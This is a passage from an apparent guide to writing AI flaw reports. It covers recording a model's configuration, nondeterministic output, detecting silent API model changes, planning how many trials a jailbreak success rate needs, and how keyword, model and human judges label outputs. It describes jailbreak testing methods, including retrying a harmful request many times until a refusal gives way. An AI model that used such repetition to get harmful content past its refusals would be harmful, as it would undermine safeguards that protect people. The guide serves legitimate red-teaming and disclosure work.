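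McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document the performance of the whole system as well as the model. Until they do, reporters can look for indirect signs of how a filter works. A guaranteed refusal would normally have the same wording every time, so varied wording suggests that a model is writing the refusals. This evidence is not conclusive, but it is a good reason for reports to include the refusals alongside the harmful answers.

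### Why doesn't temperature 0 guarantee identical output?

Even when a report gives the temperature as 0, the recipient may get different text from the same prompt. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at this temperature. The model produced 80 different responses, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

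All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The responses continued to diverge after that.

The cause is the rounding described earlier, which can make a sum depend on the order of its additions. In an extreme case, a computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The differences inside a language model are usually far smaller.

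When Thinking Machines rewrote the software to remove this effect, all 1,000 responses were identical. The rewritten software was slower, however. In a separate test with a smaller model, its best version took 42 seconds to handle 1,000 requests, while the standard software took 26 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in SGLang, a program for running language models.

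Someone who tests an open-weight model on their own computer can therefore remove this source of variation. The report should include the software and its version, the hardware, and whether the deterministic option was on. A recipient with different hardware may still get different text.

How much this matters depends on where the failure occurs in the response. In the Feynman test, a failure in the opening sentence would have appeared in all 1,000 responses, while a failure near the end might have appeared in only some of them. Responses to other prompts can diverge at the first token, for example when the model is almost equally likely to begin with a refusal or an answer.

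### How can outsiders detect a silent change?

Many API providers offer dated snapshots so that customers can keep using the same model. But customers have no simple way to check that the provider is still running it unchanged. The provider might, for example, compress the model to save money or change the software that runs it. Researchers have developed statistical tests that look for signs of such changes in the model's outputs.

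#### Comparing whole responses

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of responses to the same prompts. One set comes from the API today. The other comes from a reference, which can be a published copy of the model or the same API at an earlier date. For each pair of responses to the same prompt, the test counts the positions where both have the same token. It then calculates a distance between the sets:

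distance = average match within set A + average match within set B − 2 × average match between A and B

If the same model wrote both sets, responses should match about as well between the sets as within them, and the distance should be close to zero. Gao and colleagues measure how much the distance varies by chance when the model is the same, and set the threshold so that an unchanged model causes a false alarm 5% of the time.

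They tried this with 25 prompts and an average of 10 responses per prompt in each set. The test detected compressed models and models whose text carried hidden watermarks at a median rate of 77.4%, though it was much weaker against the mildest form of compression. When they compared entirely different models, it detected the difference every time, except between some members of the Llama family, where it succeeded about three times in four.

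In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses where an API serves a particular model) that offered Llama models and found that 11 differed from the versions Meta had published. Each check cost less than $1. A 5% false-alarm rate would produce one or two alarms among 31 unchanged endpoints, so chance is unlikely to explain all 11.

But a difference doesn't prove that a provider has altered the model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found large distances even between copies of the same model, because providers run them with different software. The test detected compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time and usually close to 5%, which is about what a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would achieve by chance.

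*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one response per prompt from the API. The tester generates several responses to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and finds where the API's response ranks among them. If the models are the same, the ranks from many prompts should be spread evenly. Outsiders can use this test for open-weight models but not for closed ones, because they have no trusted copy to compare against.

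#### Tracking token probabilities

For a closed model, the practical approach is to compare the API's behaviour with its own past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" and requests one token of output, along with the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log probability is the logarithm of the probability the model gives a token. These values vary slightly between identical requests, so the test averages them over several requests and compares the averages from two periods. It then shuffles the requests between the periods many times to see how large a difference could arise by chance.

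They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Across 290 altered versions of five small models, the method had an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for the test from Gao and colleagues. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 for the older test.

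The researchers then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. None was at OpenAI, which accounted for 19 of the endpoints. They contacted four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply, and the other two said they couldn't share details. The researchers therefore couldn't confirm how many of the suspected changes were real, although they had set a high threshold to avoid false alarms. They also couldn't tell whether a provider had changed the model or only the hardware or software that ran it.

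More basically, the method needs log probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned them.

#### Using prompts that produce a near tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes to a model from its output alone. The method uses "border inputs", prompts where two or more tokens are nearly tied as the most likely first token of the output. At temperature 0, a tiny change to the model can break the tie, so that one token appears every time.

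The method finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that produce more than one answer. It samples each of these prompts 50 times to create a baseline, then a few more times later to check for changes. The simplest version of the test raises an alarm if a token appears in one set of samples but not the other.

When two tokens are exactly tied and the model hasn't changed, three new samples will all show the same token 25% of the time, causing a false alarm. With ten new samples, the false-alarm rate drops to about 0.2%. If a change has broken the tie, the test will almost certainly detect it, because a baseline of 50 samples is extremely unlikely to have missed either token. The test won't detect a change that leaves both tokens tied.

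The full method reduces false alarms by combining results from five prompts. In laboratory tests on nine small models, it achieved an AUC of 0.9, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. At that price, the next-best method that used only outputs had an AUC of 0.61.

The researchers also checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. The change at one of them had a public explanation. On 29 January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, so anyone who requested the first model through that endpoint afterward was testing the second.

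Border inputs don't work everywhere. In a wider search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found at least one border input for up to 78%. Two other endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token it produced. The method also works best at a temperature of 0, which Anthropic's interface no longer accepts for its newer models.

A reporter who uses an API could save a baseline like this on the day of testing, for a few cents or less on a cheap model. The recipient could use it to check whether the endpoint had changed since then, although it wouldn't show whether any change had affected the flaw.

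### What can session identifiers and server logs add?

A session identifier lets the developer look up settings that the reporter couldn't see. If the developer's logs are detailed enough, they may include the model snapshot, the system prompt, the filter results and the server that handled the request.

The Claude Code problems show why this can matter more than another attempt to reproduce the failure. Anthropic didn't reproduce the problems at first, either in its own use of the tool or in its evaluations. Two unrelated changes, one of them an internal experiment, made the reasoning bug harder to find, and Anthropic took more than a week to confirm the cause. It credited users who sent reports through the tool's feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples online.

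Logs can also show the attempts where the model didn't fail. The DEF CON system recorded every prompt and output, so participants couldn't mislead the organisers by submitting only the bad responses. A reporter can provide similar evidence by listing the identifiers for every trial, including those where the model behaved well.

But a developer may not be allowed to read a conversation, even with its identifier. Willison, in *A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that privacy controls limited its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The controls protected users but made the 2025 bugs harder to investigate. A reporter should therefore submit the conversation as feedback, if the product allows it, or give the developer written permission to read it.

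Permission to view the conversation may expose personal files or information from the model's memory. It is safer to repeat the test in a new session with memory off, if the failure still appears there. If the failure appears only with memory on, the reporter has to decide how much private material to share.

Keeping logs can also discourage testing. Anthropic required Fable 5 users to let it retain their prompts and outputs for 30 days, and some evaluators responded by withholding their proprietary prompts. A short retention period reduces the privacy risk, but an identifier in a late report may be useless because the logs it refers to have already been deleted.

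Incident database staff and other developers can do little with an identifier because they cannot open the logs. If the reporter used the model through another company's product, the identifier may belong to that company rather than to the model's developer. The report should therefore still include the settings the reporter can see.

### Example of a configuration record

Longpre and colleagues point out that users of hosted software often can't see which version they are using, so an honest record will usually contain some unknowns. The reporter should write "unknown" instead of leaving a field blank, because a blank filter field, for example, could also mean there was no filter or the reporter forgot to check.

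The example below uses an invented product, Example Chat, that sometimes writes a bank-fraud email when a user asks for one. The reporter used the public website and ran the same prompt in 20 new conversations.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and access route | Example Chat, public website, free account, Firefox on Windows |
| Model name shown | "Example 4", on all 20 responses |
| Snapshot | Unknown; the website doesn't show it |
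| Model switching | No notice seen; silent switching unknown |
| System prompt | Operator's prompt unknown; no custom instructions added |
| Sampling settings | Unknown; the website offers no setting |
| Reasoning mode | "Standard", the default on the test date |
| Tools | Web search off; other tools unknown |
| Memory | Off; new conversation for each trial; no pauses |
| Input and output filters | Unknown; no block notices; wording of refusals varied |
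| Region | Tester in the Netherlands, no VPN; server location unknown |
| Date and time | 2 December 2026, 14:05 to 15:20 UTC |
| Session identifiers | All 20 attached, including those for refusals |
| Permission to read logs | Yes, for these 20 conversations only |
| Baseline for detecting changes | None; tested through the website only |

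## How many trials does a success rate need?

How many trials a reporter needs depends on what they want to claim. The reporter in the last example ran one prompt in 20 new conversations. If 8 of the 20 responses contained the bank-fraud email, the observed success rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 61%. That is enough to show that the email is not a one-in-a-hundred accident, but not enough to show whether the model writes it more than half the time.

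### One prompt as a biased coin

If the prompt and configuration stay the same, each trial works like tossing a coin with an unknown bias. The coin lands on "failure" with probability p, which is the true success rate, and the reporter tosses it n times to estimate p. Statisticians call this the binomial model. The chance of seeing exactly x failures is:

chance = C(n, x) × pˣ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

C(n, x) is the number of orders in which x failures can occur among n trials. If the true failure rate is 40%, the chance of exactly 8 failures in 20 trials is about 18%. Eight is the most likely count, but a reporter would see a different count more than 80% of the time.

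This calculation requires independent trials. A reporter can make them roughly independent by starting a new conversation each time with memory off. But if the server returns the same saved answer every time, 100 runs count as only one trial. Broadwater (2026) checked for such duplicates before estimating any rates in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. The calculation also requires the success rate to stay the same across trials, so if the provider changes the system halfway through, the combined count doesn't give the rate for either version.

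Reporters should test at the temperature users get, even though setting it to 0 would make outputs vary less. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes what is being measured. Suppose a model's first token determines whether it refuses or gives a harmful answer, and at a temperature of 1 it starts a harmful answer 45% of the time and a refusal 55% of the time. At a temperature of 0, it would nearly always refuse, and the flaw would seem to have gone. If the percentages were swapped, a flaw that occurs 55% of the time would seem to occur every time.

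### How precise is an observed rate?

The Wilson score interval is a good default for the small numbers of trials in most flaw reports. If s is the observed share of failures, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (s + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval is the centre plus or minus the margin. For 7 failures in 10 trials, the centre is 64.5% and the margin is 24.8 points, so the interval is about 40% to 89%. For 70 failures in 100 trials, the centre is 69.3% and the margin is 8.8 points, so the interval is about 60% to 78%. The observed failure rate is 70% in both cases, but only the 100-trial result supports the claim that the prompt fails more than half the time.

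Many AI evaluations use a simpler formula, s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the observed share and n is the number of trials. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results approximately follow a bell curve. Miller recommends it for evaluations with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that it is unreliable below a few hundred data points.

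They simulated 80,000 sets of results for which they knew the true rate. With 100 trials, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples caused bigger problems. The Wilson interval performed well, as did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. The Clopper–Pearson interval, often called "exact", was wider than necessary. The methods give these results:

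| Method | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 70 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple formula | 42% to 98% | 100% to 100% | 61% to 79% |
| Wilson | 40% to 89% | 72% to 100% | 60% to 78% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 35% to 93% | 69% to 100% | 60% to 79% |
| Bayesian | 39% to 89% | 72% to 100% | 60% to 78% |

The disagreement hardly matters at 100 trials with a rate near 70%. It matters a lot when a prompt fails 10 times out of 10, because the simple formula then implies that the reporter knows the rate exactly. Flaw reports often contain results like that, so they should use the Wilson or Bayesian interval. SciPy, a free programming library, can compute either.

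#### Planning for a claim of "more than half"

A reporter can work out in advance how many failures would put the whole Wilson interval above 50%. The last column below shows how often a prompt with a true failure rate of 70% would reach that count.

| Trials | Failures needed | Chance of reaching it if the true rate is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 15% |
| 20 | 15 | 42% |
| 50 | 32 | 86% |
| 100 | 60 | 99% |

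Statisticians call this calculation a power analysis. With 10 trials, the reporter would probably fail to prove a true claim, so it is better to plan for 50 from the start. A true failure rate closer to 50% requires more trials. If the true rate is 60%, the reporter needs about 200 trials for an 80% chance of proving that the prompt fails more than half the time.

### What do zero failures prove?

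A developer who tries a reported prompt 20 times and sees no failures may want to close the report. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For reasonably large n, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the "rule of three".

| Trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
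|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A flaw that never appears in 100 runs could still have a true rate near 3%. Software that computes a two-sided interval will give a slightly higher upper limit, about 3.6% or 3.7%, because it splits the 5% chance of error between the two ends.

The first row applies to a lot of published safety testing. Broadwater ran about 225 prompts three times each on four models, and 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs had no failures. For any one of those pairs, three runs without a failure can't rule out a failure rate above 50%.

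The conclusion a developer should draw from 20 clean runs depends on the reporter's claim. If the reporter measured a rate of 40%, 20 clean runs would happen by chance only about once in 27,000 attempts, so the developer is almost certainly testing a different configuration. If the reporter claimed 5%, 20 clean runs would happen by chance 36% of the time, so the developer can conclude very little.

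### How often does a pass mark give the wrong answer?

Some recipients want a simple threshold, such as the 50% rule that OpenAI applies to some reports. Suppose a recipient accepts any flaw that appears in at least 5 of 10 trials. The recipient would wrongly accept a flaw with a true rate of 40% about 37% of the time, and wrongly reject one with a true rate of 60% about 17% of the time. The error rates differ because exactly 5 of 10 counts as a pass.

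More trials reduce both errors if the mark stays at half:

| Trials | Pass mark | 40% flaw wrongly passes | 60% flaw wrongly fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 20 | 10 | 24% | 13% |
| 50 | 25 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 50 | 3% | 2% |

But even 100 trials don't settle cases close to the threshold. A flaw with a true rate of 45% would pass about 18% of the time. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a statistical framework from the UK AI Security Institute, makes a related point about capability thresholds. If a developer worries about models that score above 25% on a test, it makes little sense to treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. The paper argues that decisions should also account for the uncertainty around the score.

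For flaw reports, this could mean three outcomes instead of two. The recipient accepts the claim if the whole interval is above the threshold and rejects it if the whole interval is below. If the interval includes the threshold, someone runs more trials.

### Stopping early

Running more trials when the result is unclear can make errors more likely. Suppose a flaw has a true rate of 40%, and a report requires a rate of at least 50%. The reporter runs 10 trials and submits the report if at least 5 show the flaw. Otherwise, the reporter runs 10 more and submits if at least 10 of the 20 show it. The second chance to submit raises the probability of a wrong report from 37% to 42%. Committing to 20 trials at the start would have lowered it to 24%.

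The reporter can avoid this problem by choosing a rule that allows for repeated checks. One is the sequential probability ratio test, which compares two possible rates after every trial. To tell a 40% failure rate from a 60% one, the reporter counts failures and acceptable outputs, and stops when one count is ahead of the other by 8.

Each failure is 1.5 times as likely under a failure rate of 60% as under 40%, and each acceptable output is 1.5 times as likely under 40% as under 60%. A lead of 8 therefore supports one rate about 26 times (1.5⁸) as strongly as the other. The rule gives the wrong answer about 4% of the time at either rate and takes 37 trials on average. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 75 to be as accurate. If the true rate is exactly 50%, the test takes 64 trials on average and is equally likely to end either way, so it is sensible to set a maximum number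 of trials and report "undecided" if the test reaches it.

A simpler method is to plan a few checks, for example after 20, 50 and 100 trials, and make each one stricter. Dividing the 5% chance of error equally among three checks gives a 98.3% interval for each. For 70 failures in 100 trials, the interval widens from 60–78% to 58–80%, which still supports a claim that the failure rate is above half.

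Other methods let a tester stop at any point without planning the checks. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a range around the observed rate that is meant to contain the true rate after every trial. The tester stops once the whole range is on one side of a chosen limit. This range is wider than the Wilson interval, with a margin at 100 trials of about 17 points either way instead of about 9. Even that margin is slightly too small, because it shrinks too quickly for the guarantee to hold over an unlimited number of trials.

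*CITE* (2026) describes a method with this flexibility, which repeatedly samples a model's answers to certify which one the model gives most often. In an easy simulation with a limit of 64 samples, the method reached a conclusion 89% of the time, compared with 93% and 95% for two methods that always used a fixed number of samples. But it stopped after about 36 samples on average, which is probably a good tradeoff for a reporter who pays for every trial.

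### Repeating one prompt or testing many

Repeated runs of one prompt measure that prompt, while single runs of many prompts measure the wider class. Many reports will fall in between, with several runs of each of several prompts. It is tempting to pool the results and treat 10 prompts with 10 runs each as 100 independent trials. But runs of one prompt tend to resemble each other, so the later runs add less information about the class than the first. The design effect measures the loss:

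design effect = 1 + (k − 1)r

k is the number of runs per prompt, and r is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. r is 0 if every prompt has the same failure rate, and 1 if every prompt either always fails or never does. With 10 runs per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 100 runs then give as much information about the class as about 18 independent trials (100 ÷ 5.5).

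If 70 of those runs failed, the interval for the class would be roughly 47% to 86%, rather than 60% to 78%. The reporter could no longer claim that this kind of request fails more than half the time. The table shows other ways to divide 100 runs with the same correlation:

| Prompts | Runs of each | Equivalent independent trials for the class |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 50 | 2 | 67 |
| 20 | 5 | 33 |
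| 10 | 10 | 18 |
| 1 | 100 | 2 |

More runs of the same 10 prompts would barely help, because at this correlation any number of runs gives no more information than 20 independent trials. Miller shows the same diminishing return in an example where the prompts' true rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, which makes the correlation one third. Compared with one run per prompt, two runs reduce the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

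The correlation for harmful requests may well be higher than in these examples. In Broadwater's three-run test, most prompts never failed, a few failed every time, and a small group accounted for most of the failures.

Prompts can also resemble each other. If a reporter translates one jailbreak into ten languages, the translations are likely to succeed or fail together. Miller measured this effect with MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics questions that each appear in ten languages. Accounting for the shared questions made the standard error 1.9 times as large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error became three times as large, so the usual calculation had made the result look far more precise than it was. A reporter who includes paraphrases or translations should identify the original of each one.

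#### These prompts, or prompts like these?

The design effect matters only if the reporter wants to generalise. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, its summary of a February 2026 report, NIST, the US standards agency, separates test scores into "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on a fixed set of questions, and "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has a wider interval because another sample of questions might have been easier or harder.

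All 100 runs count as evidence for the claim that "these ten prompts fail 70% of the time on average", because it covers only those prompts. To claim that "requests for bank-fraud emails fail 70% of the time", the reporter also has to explain where the prompts came from. Ten prompts chosen because they looked likely to fail don't represent such requests in general, however many times the reporter runs them.

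Two classes of prompts with the same average can also produce quite different patterns of results. The models that NIST tested scored roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions, one about small tables and the other about logical arguments. On the table questions, their results varied less between runs of the same question but more from one question to another. In a flaw report, the pattern for tables would suggest looking for what the failing prompts have in common, while the pattern for logical arguments would suggest a weaker tendency to fail, spread over many prompts. A reporter can show which pattern occurred by listing the count for each prompt alongside the average.

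### Leaving out trials and choosing the best prompt

A reporter who runs 70 trials, sees 7 failures and throws away 60 of the acceptable outputs can report "7 of 10". Every listed trial would be real, but the failure rate across all 70 trials is 10%. Excluding a trial is sometimes justified, for example when the connection was lost or the response was empty. The reporter should decide on these reasons beforehand and state how many trials they removed. Larsen, for instance, excluded responses that the judge had not clearly labelled, and disclosed that they were fewer than 0.1% of the total.

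Searching for a good prompt causes a less obvious version of this problem. Suppose a reporter tries 100 prompts 10 times each, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 20%. A given prompt has only a 3% chance of failing at least 5 times, but there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 100 will. The reporter would then submit a prompt that appeared to fail at least half the time, and the developer would find that it fails about one time in five.

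This is known as the winner's curse. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, study it in software that automatically searches for the best prompt. They distinguish finding the prompt that scored highest during the search from estimating how well it will do on new data. The highest score is enough only for the first. In their tests on eleven open-weight models, the winner's score could overstate how well the prompt would do on new data, and reporting it could change the conclusion about whether a tuned prompt was better than the default.

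The remedy is to finish the search, then run new trials with the chosen prompt unchanged. In the example above, the winning prompt would have only a 3% chance of failing 5 or more times in 10 new trials. The report should give the success rate from the new trials alone, along with the number of prompts the reporter tried first.

Fresh runs of the same prompt are enough for a claim about that prompt. If the reporter has developed a jailbreak and claims that it works on harmful requests in general, the final test needs fresh requests as well. For such evaluations, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests using 2 to 5 items for early experiments and 70–80% of the items for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen until the final test. The percentages are a rule of thumb. If the set of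 requests is small, the final share may be too small to support a precise rate, so the reporter may need to collect more requests.

#### One attempt or the best of many?

A success rate can also be based on the best of many attempts at each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a comparison of two jailbreak methods on a Llama 2 model, one with a success rate of 31% and the other with 89%. The 31% came from one output per harmful request. The 89% came from 392 outputs per request, generated under 49 settings, and a request counted as a success if the most harmful-looking output passed the judge.

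If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. A prompt that works 1% of the time therefore has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. The 89% figure may be a reasonable estimate of how often a persistent attacker could succeed, but it can't be compared with a success rate for single attempts.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tried repetition without any jailbreak. They sent each of 160 prompts from an earlier study 50 times to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in the earlier study had reached 88%, although with a different judge. Much of a jailbreak's apparent success may therefore come from trying many times. A report should always give the success rate per attempt, and if it also gives a "best of K" rate, it should state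 K.

### Where does the published guidance differ?

Official guidance so far covers AI model evaluations, which usually have hundreds of questions and a professional team to run them. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments in January 2026 on a draft guide to automated tests. The International Network, a group of government AI bodies from ten members including the US, the UK and the EU, built on that draft in July.

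The International Network advises testers to run several trials per item, use power analysis to choose the number of items, and report confidence intervals or another measure of uncertainty. It also describes preregistration, in which testers agree on their methods before collecting data, as best practice. But its advice doesn't set a number of trials, and it excludes the two kinds of testing closest to a flaw report: adversarial testing and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The advice still applies in principle, and a reporter can do a basic version of preregistration by writing down the final prompt, the number of trials and the definition of a failure before starting.

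Researchers who do suggest a number disagree on it, partly because they measure different things. Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt. Broadwater found that for most prompts the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 runs.

Larsen tested how many runs it takes to identify a prompt's most common label (refusal, partial answer or full answer). For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the most common label from all 20 runs for 92.5% of prompts. This rose to 95.1% with three runs and 97.8% with ten. These figures are high partly because the model refused most of the prompts nearly every time, and partly because the 20 runs include the smaller sample being compared with them. Three runs may be enough to sort hundreds of prompts into rough groups, but they can't establish the success rate of one prompt.

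Broadwater's figure is closer to what a flaw report needs, but a rate that has "settled down" can still be imprecise. If a prompt fails 10 times in 50, the 95% interval for its failure rate is about 11% to 33%.

The two also take opposite approaches to temperature. Larsen recommends more runs at higher temperatures, because the most common label becomes harder to identify. Broadwater used 100 runs at a temperature of 0 but only 20 at 0.8, reasoning that failures appear sooner when outputs vary more. Either approach can make sense, because a rare failure takes many trials to find, while a failure rate near 50% takes many trials to place above or below a threshold. The reporter should base the number of trials on the expected failure rate and the intended claim, rather than on the temperature.

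Advice on analysing results from several prompts also varies. Miller adjusts the standard error for related results, as in the MGSM example. Bowyer and colleagues found that this adjustment also produces unreliable intervals when there is little data, and prefer Bayesian methods. Luettgau and colleagues and NIST favour models that group runs by prompt and prompts into wider groups. In the UK framework, the estimate for a prompt with few runs draws partly on results from similar prompts. If one prompt failed 3 times out of 3 while similar prompts rarely failed, its estimated failure rate would be well below 100%.

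Luettgau and colleagues designed their method for cases with fewer than 20 data points, which would suit expensive agent tasks. But it requires specialist software and several checks on the result, which is a lot to ask of an outside reporter. The reporter could more realistically supply the number of failures and trials for every prompt and let the recipient fit the more complex model.

### Minimum designs for common claims

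The numbers below come from the calculations above, at 95% confidence and assuming that the judge labels every output correctly. No published standard sets them. Showing that a fix has reduced a rate is a separate problem, because both the old and the new rates are uncertain.

| Claim | Minimum design | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| This failure can happen | One logged output | The output and configuration, with no rate |
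| This prompt fails more than half the time | 50 fresh trials if the rate is about 70%; 200 if it is about 60% | At least 32 failures in 50, or 114 in 200 |
| This prompt fails about X% of the time | 100 fresh trials for a margin of about 10 points; 400 for about 5 | The count and its Wilson interval |
| This prompt fails less than 3% of the time | 100 trials with no failures; 300 for less than 1% | The number of trials and the upper bound |
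| These listed prompts fail X% of the time on average | The same number of runs for each prompt, such as 10 prompts with 10 runs each | The count for every prompt |
| Requests of this kind fail X% of the time | About 100 different prompts with one run each, plus repeats of some to measure consistency | How the reporter chose the prompts, and an interval that allows for related prompts |
| This jailbreak works on new requests | Fix the jailbreak, then test it on about 100 requests that played no part in the search | The fresh result and the size of the search |
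| An attacker will succeed within K attempts | At least 100 single attempts on one prompt, or K attempts on each of many prompts | K, the rate per attempt and the rate within K attempts |

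## Who decides whether an output counts as a failure?

The trial numbers above assume that every output is labelled correctly, but changing the judge's instructions can change the measured success rate as much as changing the model. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests, then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label the answers under 12 sets of instructions. All 12 gave the same definition of harm and differed only in structure and wording. Claude labelled between 13.3% and 37.5% of the same DeepSeek V3 answers harmful, depending on the instructions, a spread of 24 points. Under the first set of instructions, the gap between the safest and least safe of the six models was only 13 points.

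GPT-4.1's rate changed by only 2 points. The effect also depended on the subject, with the rate changing by almost 40 points for copyright requests and staying at zero for harassment. Zhang had no human labels for comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment which wording was right.

### Keyword rules, model judges and people

The simplest judge is a list of phrases. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that early jailbreak studies counted a response as a success if it didn't open with a stock refusal. The keyword judge in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) is a little stricter. A response succeeds if it doesn't open with a block or error message, contains none of 30 refusal phrases and is at least 10 characters long. The rule is free to run and always gives the same text the same label,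 but it doesn't check whether the response contains what the user asked for.

A model judge is a language model that reads the request and the response and labels them according to written instructions. It can consider more than the response's opening words, but its label depends on the criteria in those instructions. Human reviewers can also consult the developer's policy and the context, but they are slow and expensive.

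Suppose the bank-fraud prompt produced the four outputs below. The labels are what each judge would probably give.

| Output | Keyword rule | Model judge: "Could a fraudster use this?" | Human: "Did the model comply?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short refusal | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| "I can't help with fraud", followed by a complete and convincing email | Acceptable | Failure | Failure |
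| A cheerful opening, followed by general advice on clear writing | Failure | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| A fraudulent email too clumsy to fool anyone | Failure | Acceptable | Failure |

The keyword rule and the human reviewer each mark two of the four outputs as failures, but they agree on only one of them. The model judge marks one. Its verdict on the clumsy email differs from the human reviewer's because the two apply different criteria, so it isn't a mistake.

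Keyword rules can make large errors. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) compares two judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 responses. The keyword judge wrongly flagged 53.2% of the acceptable responses, and a GPT-4 judge wrongly flagged 4.8%. Both missed 13.2% of the harmful ones. In *SORRY-Bench* (2024), keyword matching scored 37.4% for agreement with people, while judge models trained on human labels for the same requests mostly scored above 80%.

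### How far do model judges agree with people?

Mu tested six automatic judges on two sets of responses that people had already labelled. Five of the six ran on the same underlying model, so most of the differences came from their methods. JailbreakBench's judge gives a single verdict. StrongReject's judge checks for a refusal first, then rates how specific and convincing the response is. JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the response on each.

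JADES did best, correctly labeling 92.3% of the first dataset and 95.2% of the second. It wrongly flagged 5.8% and 3.9% of the acceptable responses. JADES and the first dataset come from the same team, which may have helped JADES there, but it also did best on the second.

When most outputs are acceptable, a judge can agree with people overall and still be wrong about many of the outputs it flags as failures. In one set of 330 responses, people had labelled 73 as successful jailbreaks. JailbreakBench's judge matched 85.5% of the human labels, but more than a third of the responses it flagged were not successful jailbreaks according to those labels.

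*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results, using 6,642 human labels. Four judge models did little better than chance at separating harmful from harmless outputs. One of them, HarmBench's classifier, had agreed with people on 88.3% of Mu's first set, but here its accuracy on answers to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for one model to 58% for another.

Most of this contradiction probably comes from the choice of outputs. In the second study, people labelled only outputs that a StrongReject judge had already flagged, which removed nearly all the obvious refusals. The result therefore means that judges struggle with suspicious outputs, which are the ones a reporter would submit as evidence. Judges may still be useful on an ordinary mixture of outputs.

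Adding more model judges may not help, because judges that share a blind spot will make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* describes kinds of requests on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On jailbreak outputs, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen3.5 scored 0.84 with each other, but only 0.59 and 0.69 with a human annotator.

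#### Disagreement between people

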